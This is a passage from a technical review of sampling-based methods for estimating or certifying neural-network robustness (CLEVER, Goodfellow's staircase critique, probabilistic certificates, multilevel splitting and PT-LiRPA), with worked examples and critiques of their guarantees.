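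On the digit networks in that comparison, estimating L by sampling was also much slower than using a relaxation of the exact method. CLEVER took 20.6 seconds, the relaxation 0.2 and the exact method itself 69.2. The relaxation gave a guaranteed upper limit on L that was 39% too high for these networks but 362% too high for the networks with ten inputs.

### Comparison with attacks and exact distances

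Weng and colleagues compared their scores with the distances at which attacks found errors. An attack's distance is an upper bound on the robustness radius, so a valid lower bound cannot exceed it. The table gives average straight-line distances for randomly chosen rival classes. The attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the network choose a given class.

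| Network | Attack's distance | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| MobileNet (ImageNet) | 0.603 | 0.439 |
| Convolutional network (CIFAR-10) | 0.372 | 0.146 |
| Convolutional network (MNIST) | 2.005 | 1.227 |
| The same, with bounded ReLUs (MNIST) | 1.923 | 2.565 |

Most scores are below the attack's distance and of the same order of magnitude. The exception is the last row, where the score must have been wrong for at least some images. The score did worse on a small CIFAR-10 network when the rival was the runner-up class, averaging 0.599 against an attack distance of 0.262.

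Averages can hide errors on individual images. For Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack's distance on 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the rival class, compared with at most 4% for ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was usually small, but a stronger attack could have exposed more errors. When distance was measured as the largest change in any coordinate, the score never exceeded an attack's distance on these three networks, but it was typically only about a sixth of the shortest distance found.

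*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which shares authors with the CLEVER paper, compared average CLEVER scores with exact average distances on two networks small enough for the exact distances to be computed. The average score was 0.043 for the first network and 0.039 for the second, while the exact averages were 0.078 and 0.068. The paper lists the CLEVER scores as "uncertified" and introduces Fast-Lip, which replaces the sampled L with a guaranteed upper limit. Fast-Lip finds which ReLUs could switch on or off in the ball, then calculates how large each entry of the gradient could become. Its average distances for the two networks were 0.027 and 0.014.

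Guarantees were much weaker for larger networks. For one with four layers of 1,024 units, the best guaranteed distance was 0.008, while CLEVER gave 0.079 and an attack found errors at 0.130. CLEVER was attractive because it gave a plausible estimate even when the distance that could be proved safe was very small.

The score can stay below the robustness radius even when L is too low, because the formula assumes that the lead shrinks at the steepest possible rate all the way to the boundary. In real networks it rarely does, so the formula with the correct L usually gives a distance well below the radius. If that distance is less than 63% of the radius, the score stays below the radius even when L is 37% too low. Without the exact radius, though, nobody can tell whether this is true of a particular network.

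### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking is anything that makes a network's gradients useless to an attack without removing the counterexamples. Goodfellow argued that it misleads CLEVER in the same way, and gave a simple construction. Before an input reaches the network, a staircase function rounds each coordinate up to the next of c levels per unit:

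h(x) = ⌈cx⌉ / c.

With c = 255, this makes almost no difference to an ordinary image. But the combined function f(h(x)) is flat on every step and changes only at the jumps, which a random sample hits with probability zero. All the sampled gradients are therefore zero, and CLEVER scores the network as if it were constant.

Suppose the earlier linear classifier receives its image through this staircase, the pixel values of x₀ are multiples of 1/255, and half of the weights are +1 and half are −1. The robustness radius falls only slightly, from 0.0163 to 0.0157, but the estimated slope falls from 3,072 to zero, so the score rises to its cap of 5.

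CLEVER is intended only for functions with a Lipschitz constant, and a function with jumps has none. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. The smoothed staircase has a Lipschitz constant, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient arbitrarily small.

For images, the ramps have to be extremely narrow for sampling to miss them. Goodfellow's illustration uses ramps that take up a fifth of each step. With 3,072 coordinates, about 614 would then be on a ramp in any one sample, each with five times its usual slope. On average, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries would be about the same as without the staircase, so nothing would be hidden. For a 98% chance that all 512,000 samples miss every ramp, the ramps would have to take up about one part in 10¹¹ of each step. Such a staircase is still a valid counterexample to any claim of a guarantee,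 but single-precision arithmetic could not represent ramps that narrow, and they would turn back into jumps.

Goodfellow's objection also concerned finite precision. Computers round every number to a fixed number of bits, so any function that changes does so in small jumps. Strictly, no program can satisfy the condition that CLEVER requires. This matters in practice when rounding removes a gradient. For example, a sigmoid unit's output levels off for large inputs, and if the input is large enough, the computed gradient is exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

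The bounded ReLU network in the table may be a case of masking in a trained network. A bounded ReLU is a ReLU with a ceiling on its output, and a unit at its ceiling passes on no gradient. Adding the ceilings more than doubled the CLEVER score, from 1.227 to 2.565, but the attack found errors slightly closer to the inputs than before. Samples at a distance of 5 may have pushed many units to their ceilings. Weng and colleagues did not test this explanation and took the higher score as a sign that the defence worked.

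### What the reply answers

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied in October of that year. They pointed out that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know how their network processes its input. A designer who knows about the staircase can run the network on the rounded input h(x) but compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there:

gradient of f(h(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at h(x).

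The substitution, which researchers had already used to attack defended networks, relies on h(x) being close to x. Weng and colleagues tried it on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two kinds of masking: JPEG compression and reducing each colour value from eight bits to three. Without the substitution, masking would be expected to raise the scores. With it, the scores fell by 19% to 28%. For random rival classes, for example, the average fell from 0.356 to 0.278 with JPEG compression and to 0.262 with three-bit colours.

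This works well for masking that the user knows about and can approximate, but it does not help with masking that nobody has noticed, such as saturated units inside the network. Weng and colleagues argue that they avoid saturation by using the raw scores rather than the final probabilities, but this removes the problem only in the last layer. They also suggest that Goodfellow's concern applies to gradients estimated from small differences in output. But the staircase's true gradient is zero at almost every point, so exact differentiation also gives zero.

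The corrected score is not a lower bound for the network with the staircase, even if the estimate of L is perfect. With three bits there are only eight levels, and a tiny change can make a value at the edge of a step drop by a whole level. If many values are near an edge, a very small perturbation can change the rounded image a lot. The substituted gradient does not reflect these jumps.

The reply also introduced a second version of the score for smooth networks. It uses the size b of the gradient at x₀, which is easy to compute, and samples only the curvature. If the curvature in the ball is at most a, the lead at distance t is at least g_j(x₀) − bt − at²/2, and the safe distance is the t at which this bound reaches zero. In tests on a CIFAR-10 network, the new score was higher than the old one for 82% of images when the rival was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when it was a random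 class. The new score has no stronger guarantee than the old one, because a is also an endpoint fitted to sampled maxima.

Sampled margins would have revealed the plain staircase. In the linear example at ε = 8/255, every gradient is zero, but the margins would still vary with a standard deviation of about 1.00 because each sample lands on different steps. M̂ would therefore be about as informative as it was without the staircase, although still far above M*. Sampled margins can also be used to check CLEVER. If the lead at any sample differs from its value at x₀ by more than the estimated L times the distance between the points, the estimate of L is too low. This check needs almost no extra computation, because a program already computes the scores to get the gradients. Passing the check doesn't confirm the estimate, because slopes between random points are usually much smaller than L.

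### Later assessments and uses

Later papers on Lipschitz estimation treat CLEVER as an estimate. *LipBaB* (2021), which introduces another exact method for ReLU networks, calls it a heuristic. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write that such methods work on large networks and often give estimates close to the true value, but provide no formal certificate. However, *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026), which uses CLEVER, describes it as "a reliable and well-established measure of local adversarial robustness". That description is too strong, because for one network the score exceeded a known attack distance on up to a quarter of the images.

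Engineers use the same kind of fit to estimate a system's Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the system can change. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) suggests fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest slopes in recorded data. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) also calculates the standard error of the endpoint and aims to overestimate the constant, but the standard error covers only the uncertainty of the fit, not the chance that the data missed a steep region. *Spatiotemporal Tubes for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks in Unknown Systems* (2024) cites a result that the estimate approaches the true constant only as the number of samples grows without limit and the paired points get ever closer together.

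Extreme value theory is better justified when the aim is to predict the worst of a larger number of random draws. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses it to estimate how likely a language model is to behave badly on the worst of a million queries, for example, after testing far fewer. It plots the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of the number of queries, fits a straight line to them, and extends the line. The forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the chance that the worst of n new queries will exceed a given level of risk. Both forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which is no longer true when an attacker chooses the query or the perturbation.

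## A probability guarantee from the smallest sampled margin

Random samples can miss a narrow dip in the margin however many are drawn, but a large sample is unlikely to miss a wide one. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) bases a certificate on this fact. The method draws random perturbations of an input, runs the network on each and finds the smallest margin, M̂. If M̂ is positive and the sample is large enough, the method certifies that random noise makes the network err with probability at most p. M̂ is good evidence for this claim, which concerns how much of the perturbation ball fails rather than the worst point in it.

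### How many samples the guarantee needs

Suppose that the network fails on a fraction p of the ball. One uniform random sample passes with probability 1 − p, so N independent samples all pass with probability

(1 − p)^N.

To keep this below an accepted risk δ (here a probability, not a perturbation), N must be at least

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)), or roughly ln(1/δ)/p.

For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives 11,508 samples. A network that fails on more than a fraction p is even less likely to pass every sample. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, because each sample counts only as a pass or a failure.

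The risk δ bounds the chance, before sampling, that a bad network will pass the test. It is not the chance that a network is bad given that it has passed. If every network in a batch fails on 0.002 of the ball, each has about a one in ten billion chance of passing, but any that passes gets a false certificate.

The same argument works at levels of the margin other than zero. In a companion paper, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, define a probabilistic robustness level. Call it M_p. It is the largest number such that at most a fraction p of the ball has a margin below it, so it is never less than M*. If M̂ is greater than M_p, every sample must have a margin above M_p. Each sample does so with probability at most 1 − p, and all N do so with probability at most (1 − p)^N. Hence

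M* ≤ M̂ ≤ M_p,

where the left inequality always holds and the right one holds with confidence 1 − δ. The figure that overestimates the worst margin is therefore a safe lower bound on the margin that all but a fraction p of the ball reaches.

Control engineers had this result long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, 1997) derived explicit sample sizes for control systems with uncertain parameters. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (Chen and Zhou, 2008) extended the theory to quantities whose distribution is not continuous. This extension matters for ReLU networks because their margin can be constant over part of the ball.

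Anderson and Sojoudi reach the guarantee by another route, the scenario approach. They start from an optimisation problem, which is to find the largest r such that a random perturbation leaves a margin of at least r with probability at least 1 − p. The probability makes this hard to solve, so the scenario approach replaces it with one simple condition per sample: the margin at that sample must be at least r. The largest r that meets all N conditions is M̂. A general theorem about such problems then gives a sufficient sample size,

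N ≥ (2/p) · (ln(1/δ) + 1),

where the 1 is the number of unknowns. For the same p and δ this comes to 25,026 samples, more than twice as many as the direct formula. The theorem is more useful when there are several unknowns. In the companion paper, Anderson and Sojoudi use the scenario approach to fit a region around the sampled outputs, which shows where the network's scores are likely to fall as well as whether they are safe.

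Requiring no failures makes the test strict. To have an even chance of passing with 25,026 samples, a network must fail on no more than about 1 in 36,000 points of the ball, although the certificate only bounds the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. By a binomial calculation, a test that allowed up to six failures in 25,026 samples would support the same guarantee.

### Radii for handwritten digits

Anderson and Sojoudi applied the test to networks that classify MNIST digits. For each of ten images, they picked a rival class at random, then searched for the largest radius at which the correct class scored higher than that rival on every sample. They drew new samples at each radius. δ is the risk at a single radius, so a search over 20 radii has a total risk of up to 20δ, which is still only 0.0002 at their setting.

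They compared their results with those of *PROVEN*, an earlier method by Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018). PROVEN finds a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball, as some relaxations do, and bounds the probability that noise makes this function negative. It uses no samples, so its result has no risk δ, but it requires noise that is Gaussian or independent across coordinates. The table gives average radii for p = 0.001.

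| Network | Worst-case radius | PROVEN | Sampling | Sampling ÷ PROVEN | Sampling ÷ worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 2 layers of 20 | 0.0275 | 0.0486 | 0.350 | 7 | 13 |
| ReLU, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0553 | 0.607 | 11 | 19 |
| ReLU, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0240 | 0.0353 | 0.645 | 18 | 27 |
| ReLU, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.569 | 44 | 59 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0178 | 0.0217 | 0.384 | 18 | 22 |
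| Tanh, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0068 | 0.0075 | 0.473 | 64 | 69 |

Anderson and Sojoudi summarise the gain over PROVEN as nearly 50 times. The comparison is reasonable because both methods bound the same probability. PROVEN's linear function must stay below the margin over the whole ball, and it fits worse as the ball grows. On linear classifiers, where the function is exact, the sampled radii were only about 1.6 times as large as PROVEN's at p = 0.001.

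Unlike the probability guarantee, a worst-case radius covers every perturbation within it. For the four-layer ReLU network, no perturbation of size up to 0.0096 can make the rival win. At a radius of 0.569, at most one random perturbation in 1,000 does. Both statements can be true of a network that has a counterexample at a distance of 0.02.

The ratio of 59 probably also exaggerates the difference between random and worst-case noise. The worst-case figures come from a relaxation called CROWN, which gives only a lower bound on the smallest distortion an adversary needs, although Anderson and Sojoudi describe them as the smallest distortion itself. For a linear classifier with 784 inputs, errors would start to appear among 25,026 uniform samples at a noise radius no more than about 12 times the true robustness radius. The larger ratios in the table suggest that CROWN's radii are well below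 the true ones, that the boundaries are far from flat, or both.

Each sampled radius covers only one of the nine rival classes, although using the full margin, which takes the strongest rival at each point, would need no extra samples. The radii are also very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of up to 0.569 pushes about half of the black pixels below 0 in every sample, so hardly any of the sampled points are possible images.

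Sampling took longer than PROVEN when p was small. On the four-layer ReLU network, it took 535 seconds at p = 0.001, while PROVEN took 67. At p = 0.25, where about 100 samples per radius are enough, sampling took 1.5 seconds and PROVEN took 55. On more than 48,000 new samples around one image, the ReLU networks had error rates of at most 0.3% at the radii certified for p = 0.25, which again shows how strict the test is.

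### Samples from near the surface

The guarantee holds for the distribution that produced the samples. Suppose that a program draws a share λ of them uniformly and the rest from the surface of the ball. If u is the failure rate under uniform sampling and b the rate on the surface, then the failure rate of the mixture is λu + (1 − λ)b. When all the samples pass, the test bounds this mixture by p. Since b cannot be negative,

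λu ≤ p, hence u ≤ p/λ.

If half the samples are uniform, a certificate for p = 0.001 shows only that uniform noise causes errors at a rate of at most 0.002. If none are uniform, it gives no bound on that rate. In the half-uniform case, counting only the uniform samples gives almost the same bound, so the surface samples barely affect it. They may still reveal a counterexample that uniform samples would miss.

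Without N and the share of uniform samples, readers cannot convert the values of M̂ in the Difficulty Profile into a bound on any failure rate. The samples must also be independent. The guarantee does not hold if a program moves its samples towards low margins or repeats the test until the network passes.

### How a tiny failure rate can coexist with a counterexample

In the earlier linear example with 3,072 coordinates, a million uniform samples gave an M̂ of about 45.1, while M* was −46.4. With δ = 0.00001, those samples show that at most about one part in 87,000 of the ball has a margin below 45.1. This bound is correct, even though the classifier has counterexamples at about half the allowed distance.

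The points whose 3,072 coordinates have all moved in the harmful direction, by any amount, make up about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the ball (2⁻³⁰⁷²). If a network failed only at those points, a test would need about 10⁹²⁶ samples to have a good chance of finding a failure. Each tenfold reduction in p requires ten times as many samples, so no feasible number of samples comes close.

A known Lipschitz constant L does link the share of the ball that fails to the worst point. Every point within a distance r of the minimum has a margin of at most M* + Lr, and these points fill at least (r/2ε)^d of the ball. If that share is greater than p, at least one of them must have a margin of M̂ or more, because only a fraction p of the ball lies below M̂. It follows that, with confidence 1 − δ,

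M* ≥ M̂ − 2εL · p^(1/d).

With five inputs and p = 0.001, the amount subtracted is about 0.5εL, half the εL that the single-sample bound of the first section subtracts from the margin at x₀. With d inputs, the amount subtracted is less than εL only if p is below 2⁻ᵈ. For 3,072 inputs, this threshold is again 10⁻⁹²⁵.

### Steering samples towards low margins

Plain sampling is a slow way to measure a failure rate of one in a billion, because nearly every sample passes and contributes little. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Their usual settings work as follows:

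1. Draw 10,000 uniform samples from the ball and compute their margins.
2. Set a level so that a tenth of the samples have margins at or below it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the remaining samples at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or raises the margin above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a new, lower level until the level reaches zero.

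Each full round multiplies the estimated failure rate by 0.1, and the last round multiplies it by the share of samples that fail. If six levels stay above zero and 30% of the samples then fail, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. When no counterexample exists, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold and reports a rate of zero.

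Webb and colleagues tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already settled 500 properties of this network, of which 172 had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took about three minutes to draw ten billion points for each property and missed the counterexamples for eight of them. For those eight properties, M̂ was still positive after ten billion samples, even though the network has only six inputs.

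On larger image classifiers, with up to about two million parameters, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for both methods to measure. But this agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate for rare failures, and the method as published gave no guarantee for a finite number of samples. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, later recast splitting as a test of whether the failure rate is below a critical level, with finite-sample guarantees.

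One reason splitting can miss a counterexample is that the failing share may be below the stopping threshold. In the linear example, a standard Chernoff bound puts the failing share of the ball below 10⁻⁵⁹¹. The margin decreases steadily towards the failing corner, but with a threshold of e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹), which Webb and colleagues used in one experiment, the program would stop long before it got there and report a failing share of zero.

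The failing region may also be isolated. Suppose the margin falls gently to 0.2 in one part of the ball and drops below zero in a tiny region elsewhere. If none of the first 10,000 samples lands in that region, the surviving samples gather around the 0.2 minimum, and the levels approach 0.2 without passing it. Small random steps are unlikely to reach the failing region from there. The hidden failures in SoundnessBench are probably like this. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss counterexamples in a sufficiently small region, including one with zero volume.

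### Random noise or the worst case

Webb and colleagues argue that for most applications it is better to estimate how often a network fails than to prove whether it can fail. A network that recognises objects in front of a car will almost certainly have some counterexamples, and a manufacturer cannot tell from a proof that one exists whether the car is safe enough to sell. Measuring the failure rate can also reveal changes that would not show up in a yes-or-no answer. In one of their experiments, training a digit classifier to resist perturbations of up to 0.1 at first also made failures rarer for perturbations of up to 0.3, but after about 20 rounds of training those failures became more common again.

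They concede that the nearest counterexample may matter more when an adversary chooses the perturbation. An attacker can follow a gradient to a failure region that fills only 10⁻⁵⁹¹ of the ball, so a low failure rate under random sampling does not protect against such an attack.

Even without an attacker, the result depends on the assumed noise distribution. A positive M* rules out errors under every distribution on the ball, but a bound on the failure rate under uniform sampling need not hold under other distributions. Fog or a tilted camera changes many pixels together, and such changes may occupy almost none of the ball's volume. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu studied which distribution is reasonable for control systems and defended the uniform one under two worst-case criteria. Their setting is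 a box of uncertain parameters, which resembles independent sensor noise much more than fog.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on how often the network runs. If a network processes 30 camera frames a second, with new noise in each frame, a failure rate of 0.001 would produce an error about every 33 seconds. A failure rate is the right measure for noise whose distribution engineers know and can sample, provided they consider how often errors would occur when they set p. It cannot replace a worst-case certificate when someone may be searching for a failure.

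In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) treat the inputs as random but the perturbations as worst-case. They draw random inputs and use a separate program, called a robustness oracle, to estimate how far each one is from its nearest counterexample. For each level of the network's confidence in its answer, they record the smallest distance among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence. This distance supports the same kind of claim as the smallest sampled margin: few future inputs with at least that confidence will have a smaller distance.

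In one setting, they used 989,534 images to show, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% of such inputs fall short. The result holds at once for every confidence level that enough of the sampled inputs reach. The direct formula would need only about 53,000 images, but it would cover just one confidence level and one distance, both fixed in advance.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the oracle. In some experiments, Blohm and colleagues used a relaxation, which gives a distance that is certainly safe. In others, they used projected gradient descent, so the guarantee covers only the counterexamples that this attack would find.

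Of 230 runs, 211 gave results consistent with separate test images. Some of the 19 exceptions may have occurred because the inputs were made by adding noise to existing images instead of collecting new ones. The paper proves a version of the guarantee that allows for such a mismatch, but it weakens quickly. If the two distributions differ by just half a percentage point in the probability they give to some event, the 1% bound in the setting above exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

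*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) starts from randomized smoothing, which changes the classifier so that random samples can give a worst-case guarantee. The new classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the vote only by a limited amount. The averaging therefore gives the new classifier a limit on slope that the original network lacks. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 99% of copies get the same answer, no perturbation with a straight-line length below 1.16 can change the result. This guarantee does not cover the original network.

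Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, cite smoothing as a reason to tolerate inputs with a very low failure rate, because smoothing can reduce the harm from attacks when failures are rare enough. This reason applies only to people who deploy the smoothed classifier, which requires thousands of runs for every input.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce this computation with a proxy certificate. They run the full certificate on a few hundred typical inputs and use the results to set a threshold on the score from a single noisy run. They choose the threshold so that, averaged over future inputs, the proxy has at most a 5% chance of approving an answer that a perturbation has changed. This limit holds for any perturbation of the allowed size.

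On ImageNet photographs with perturbations of length 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of inputs and the full certificate approved 70%. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. Certification took one run instead of 1,950, although choosing the answer by vote still took another 50. At a length of 0.5, the proxy approved only 29% of inputs, compared with 55% for the full certificate.

The 5% limit applies to all inputs together, so particular classes can have a higher rate of false approvals. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the perturbation but not which inputs arrive. An attacker who can also choose the inputs could pick them from the classes where the proxy is least reliable.

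## Sampled bounds used inside a verifier

Most of the probability guarantees in the previous section are based only on the network's outputs. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use samples inside a verifier. Their method, PT-LiRPA, replaces the guaranteed range for each neuron in an ordinary relaxation with the range seen in random samples. This gives tighter bounds on the margin, but a positive lower bound no longer proves that the network is robust.

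### From sampled ranges to a verdict

LiRPA stands for linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis, the family of methods that includes CROWN. These methods place each ReLU between two straight lines, and to do so they need a range [l, u] for the ReLU's input z over the perturbation ball. If l is positive, the ReLU simply passes z on, and if u is negative, it always outputs zero. If the range includes both signs, the method uses

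αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line is loosest at z = 0, where it is 0.5 too high for the range [−1, 1] and 0.3 too high for [−0.6, 0.6], so narrower ranges give tighter bounds. Finding a neuron's exact range is generally as hard as verifying the network, so ordinary methods use a range that is guaranteed to contain it. A sampled range never extends beyond the exact range, but it can miss values the neuron can take.

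PT-LiRPA works as follows:

1. Run a gradient attack, and stop if it finds a counterexample.
2. Draw uniform samples from the ball, run the network on them, and record the smallest and largest input to each neuron.
3. Widen each range by an estimate of what the samples missed.
4. Place the lines and combine them, from the output back to the input, into one linear function that is meant to lie below the margin.
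5. Find the minimum of this function over the whole ball. If it is positive, report that the network is robust.
6. Otherwise, split the problem into parts and repeat from step 2 on each part.

Because of step 5, the result can be much better than M̂. A linear classifier has no ReLUs, so the method would give its true minimum M* exactly, however few samples it drew. The method uses the samples only to decide which ReLUs can switch and where the lines go.

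### What Wilks's limits guarantee

In 1942 the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out how much of a population lies between the extremes of a sample. Such extremes are called tolerance limits. For a single neuron, Marzari and colleagues want confidence ψ that at least a share R of the ball gives the neuron an input within its sampled range. Their formula for the number of samples is

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln R,

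which comes to 4,603 for ψ = 0.99 and R = 0.999. This is the direct formula from the previous section, and it is correct for one end of the range. For both ends, the confidence is 1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ, and the same guarantee takes about 6,600 samples. The difference is obvious with one sample. Its range is a single value, yet the one-ended formula gives 50% confidence that this value covers half the ball.

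For a network with m neurons, the proof uses separate samples for each neuron. Each neuron's range can miss a share (1 − R)/m of the ball, and this bound must hold with confidence ψ^(1/m). As the proof works back through the layers, the confidences multiply to ψ and the missed shares add up to at most 1 − R. The linear function is therefore below the margin on at least a share R of the ball, with confidence ψ.

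This requires many more samples. With 2,048 neurons and the same ψ and R, the formula gives 25 million per neuron, but the experiments use at most 350,000. With that many, up to 7% of the ball could fall outside some neuron's range. For one tested network, with about 45,000 neurons, this limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Testing the margin directly would be better. If 350,000 sampled margins are all positive, then with 99% confidence at most about 1 in 76,000 points of the ball fails, whatever the size of the network.

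### Widening the ranges

Marzari and colleagues call this guarantee weak, because it leaves out part of the ball. To cover the rest, they use extreme value theory, as CLEVER does, and lower the bottom of each range by

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest sampled values, p is the accepted risk, and a describes how quickly values become rare near the minimum. They estimate a from the samples and treat the top of the range in the same way. Each neuron has two limits that could fail, so the confidence for the whole network is at least 1 − 2mp.

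The exponent in this formula appears to be inverted. The theory assumes that the share of the ball with values within t of the minimum grows as tᵃ, so the exponent should be −1/a. For a = 2 and p = 0.01, the gap between the two smallest values should be multiplied by 199 instead of 49.

The choice of p matters more. For one network with 2,048 neurons, Marzari and colleagues use p = 0.01 and report an average widening of 8.78% of the smallest sampled value. They describe this as 99% confidence, but 1 − 2mp is then about −40, so there is no guarantee. Confidence of 99% for the whole network needs a p of about 0.0000024, which makes the widening at least 4,100 times as large. The average widening would then be about 360 times the smallest sampled value, making the ranges useless. Their later experiments are supposed to meet the 99% requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the tight bounds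 they report. The code might explain this, but in November 2025 the project's page, *ProbVerNet* by lmarza, still listed it as "coming soon".

Splitting the problem weakens the guarantee further. Every part gets new sampled ranges, and the final verdict is only reliable if all of them are wide enough. With k parts, the lower bound on the confidence drops from 1 − 2mp to 1 − 2kmp. If 2mp is 0.01, the bound reaches zero at 100 parts.

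The theory also assumes a smooth tail, which ReLU networks may not have. Marzari and colleagues propose splitting every ReLU that can switch between active and inactive, so that the network is linear on each piece. This satisfies the assumption, but k such ReLUs give up to 2ᵏ pieces, and sampling every piece would be about as hard as exact verification.

In the paper's worked example, the sampled bounds are still too narrow after widening. The network has two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 3, and four hidden neurons. After 10,000 samples and the widening, the upper limits for two of the neurons are 6.99 and 19.92, but the input (2, 3) gives them values of 7 and 20. The final lower bound of −34.91 is still valid, since the true minimum is −33, because the relaxation is loose enough to compensate for the error. CROWN's guaranteed bound is looser, at −42.

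### How a missed value hides a counterexample

There isn't always enough slack. Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, and let s be their sum. It has two neurons, one feeding the other:

z₁ = s − 1.9, z₂ = 10 · ReLU(z₁) − 0.5, margin = 0.3 − ReLU(z₂).

At the corner (1, 1), z₁ is 0.1 and z₂ is 0.5, so the margin is −0.2 and the corner is a counterexample. But z₁ is positive only where s exceeds 1.9, a region that covers 1/800 of the ball. A set of 500 uniform samples misses that region entirely slightly more than half the time.

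When they do, z₂ is −0.5 at every sample. Its sampled range is a single negative value, so the method treats the second neuron as always off. It then calculates a margin of 0.3 everywhere and reports that the network is robust. Widening does not help, because the gap between the two largest values of z₂ is zero. Splitting does not help either, because the method stops as soon as the bound is positive. The attack in step 1 would probably have missed the corner too, since the margin is flat wherever s is below 1.95.

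Wilks's guarantee holds throughout. With 500 samples, it allows up to 0.9% of the ball to lie beyond a neuron's upper limit. Only 0.125% lies beyond the limit for z₂, but that region contains the counterexample.

A guaranteed range avoids the error. Interval propagation gives [−0.5, 0.5] for z₂ and a lower bound of −0.2 for the margin, so the verifier keeps searching. More samples would also avoid it with two inputs, but not with many. With 16 inputs and a threshold of 15.9 instead of 1.9, the margin at the worst corner is still −0.2, but the first neuron switches on in only about 7 × 10⁻³⁵ of the ball's volume.

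In networks with many inputs, sampled ranges are often much narrower than the true ranges. A first-layer neuron is a linear function of the input, so the formulas for the linear classifier apply. For a digit image with 784 inputs and weights in a random direction, 350,000 uniform samples would reach only about 12% of the largest possible change in the neuron's value. If a neuron starts at 1 and can fall to −1, the lowest sampled value would be about 0.76, and the method would treat the neuron as always on. Sampling is also unnecessary in this layer, because interval propagation gives the exact range.

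### What the experiments show

Marzari and colleagues measured the largest perturbation that each method certified, averaged over ten images per network. The table shows results for five of their seven networks. All PT-LiRPA results use 350,000 samples and a stated confidence of 99%.

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
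| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

PT-LiRPA's radii are 1.6 to 3.6 times CROWN's. The other two columns are less comparable, because PROVEN bounds the failure rate under random noise and smoothing certifies a different classifier. A larger radius is an improvement only if there is no counterexample within it. The July 2025 version of the paper gives neither exact radii for these images nor the distances at which attacks succeed.

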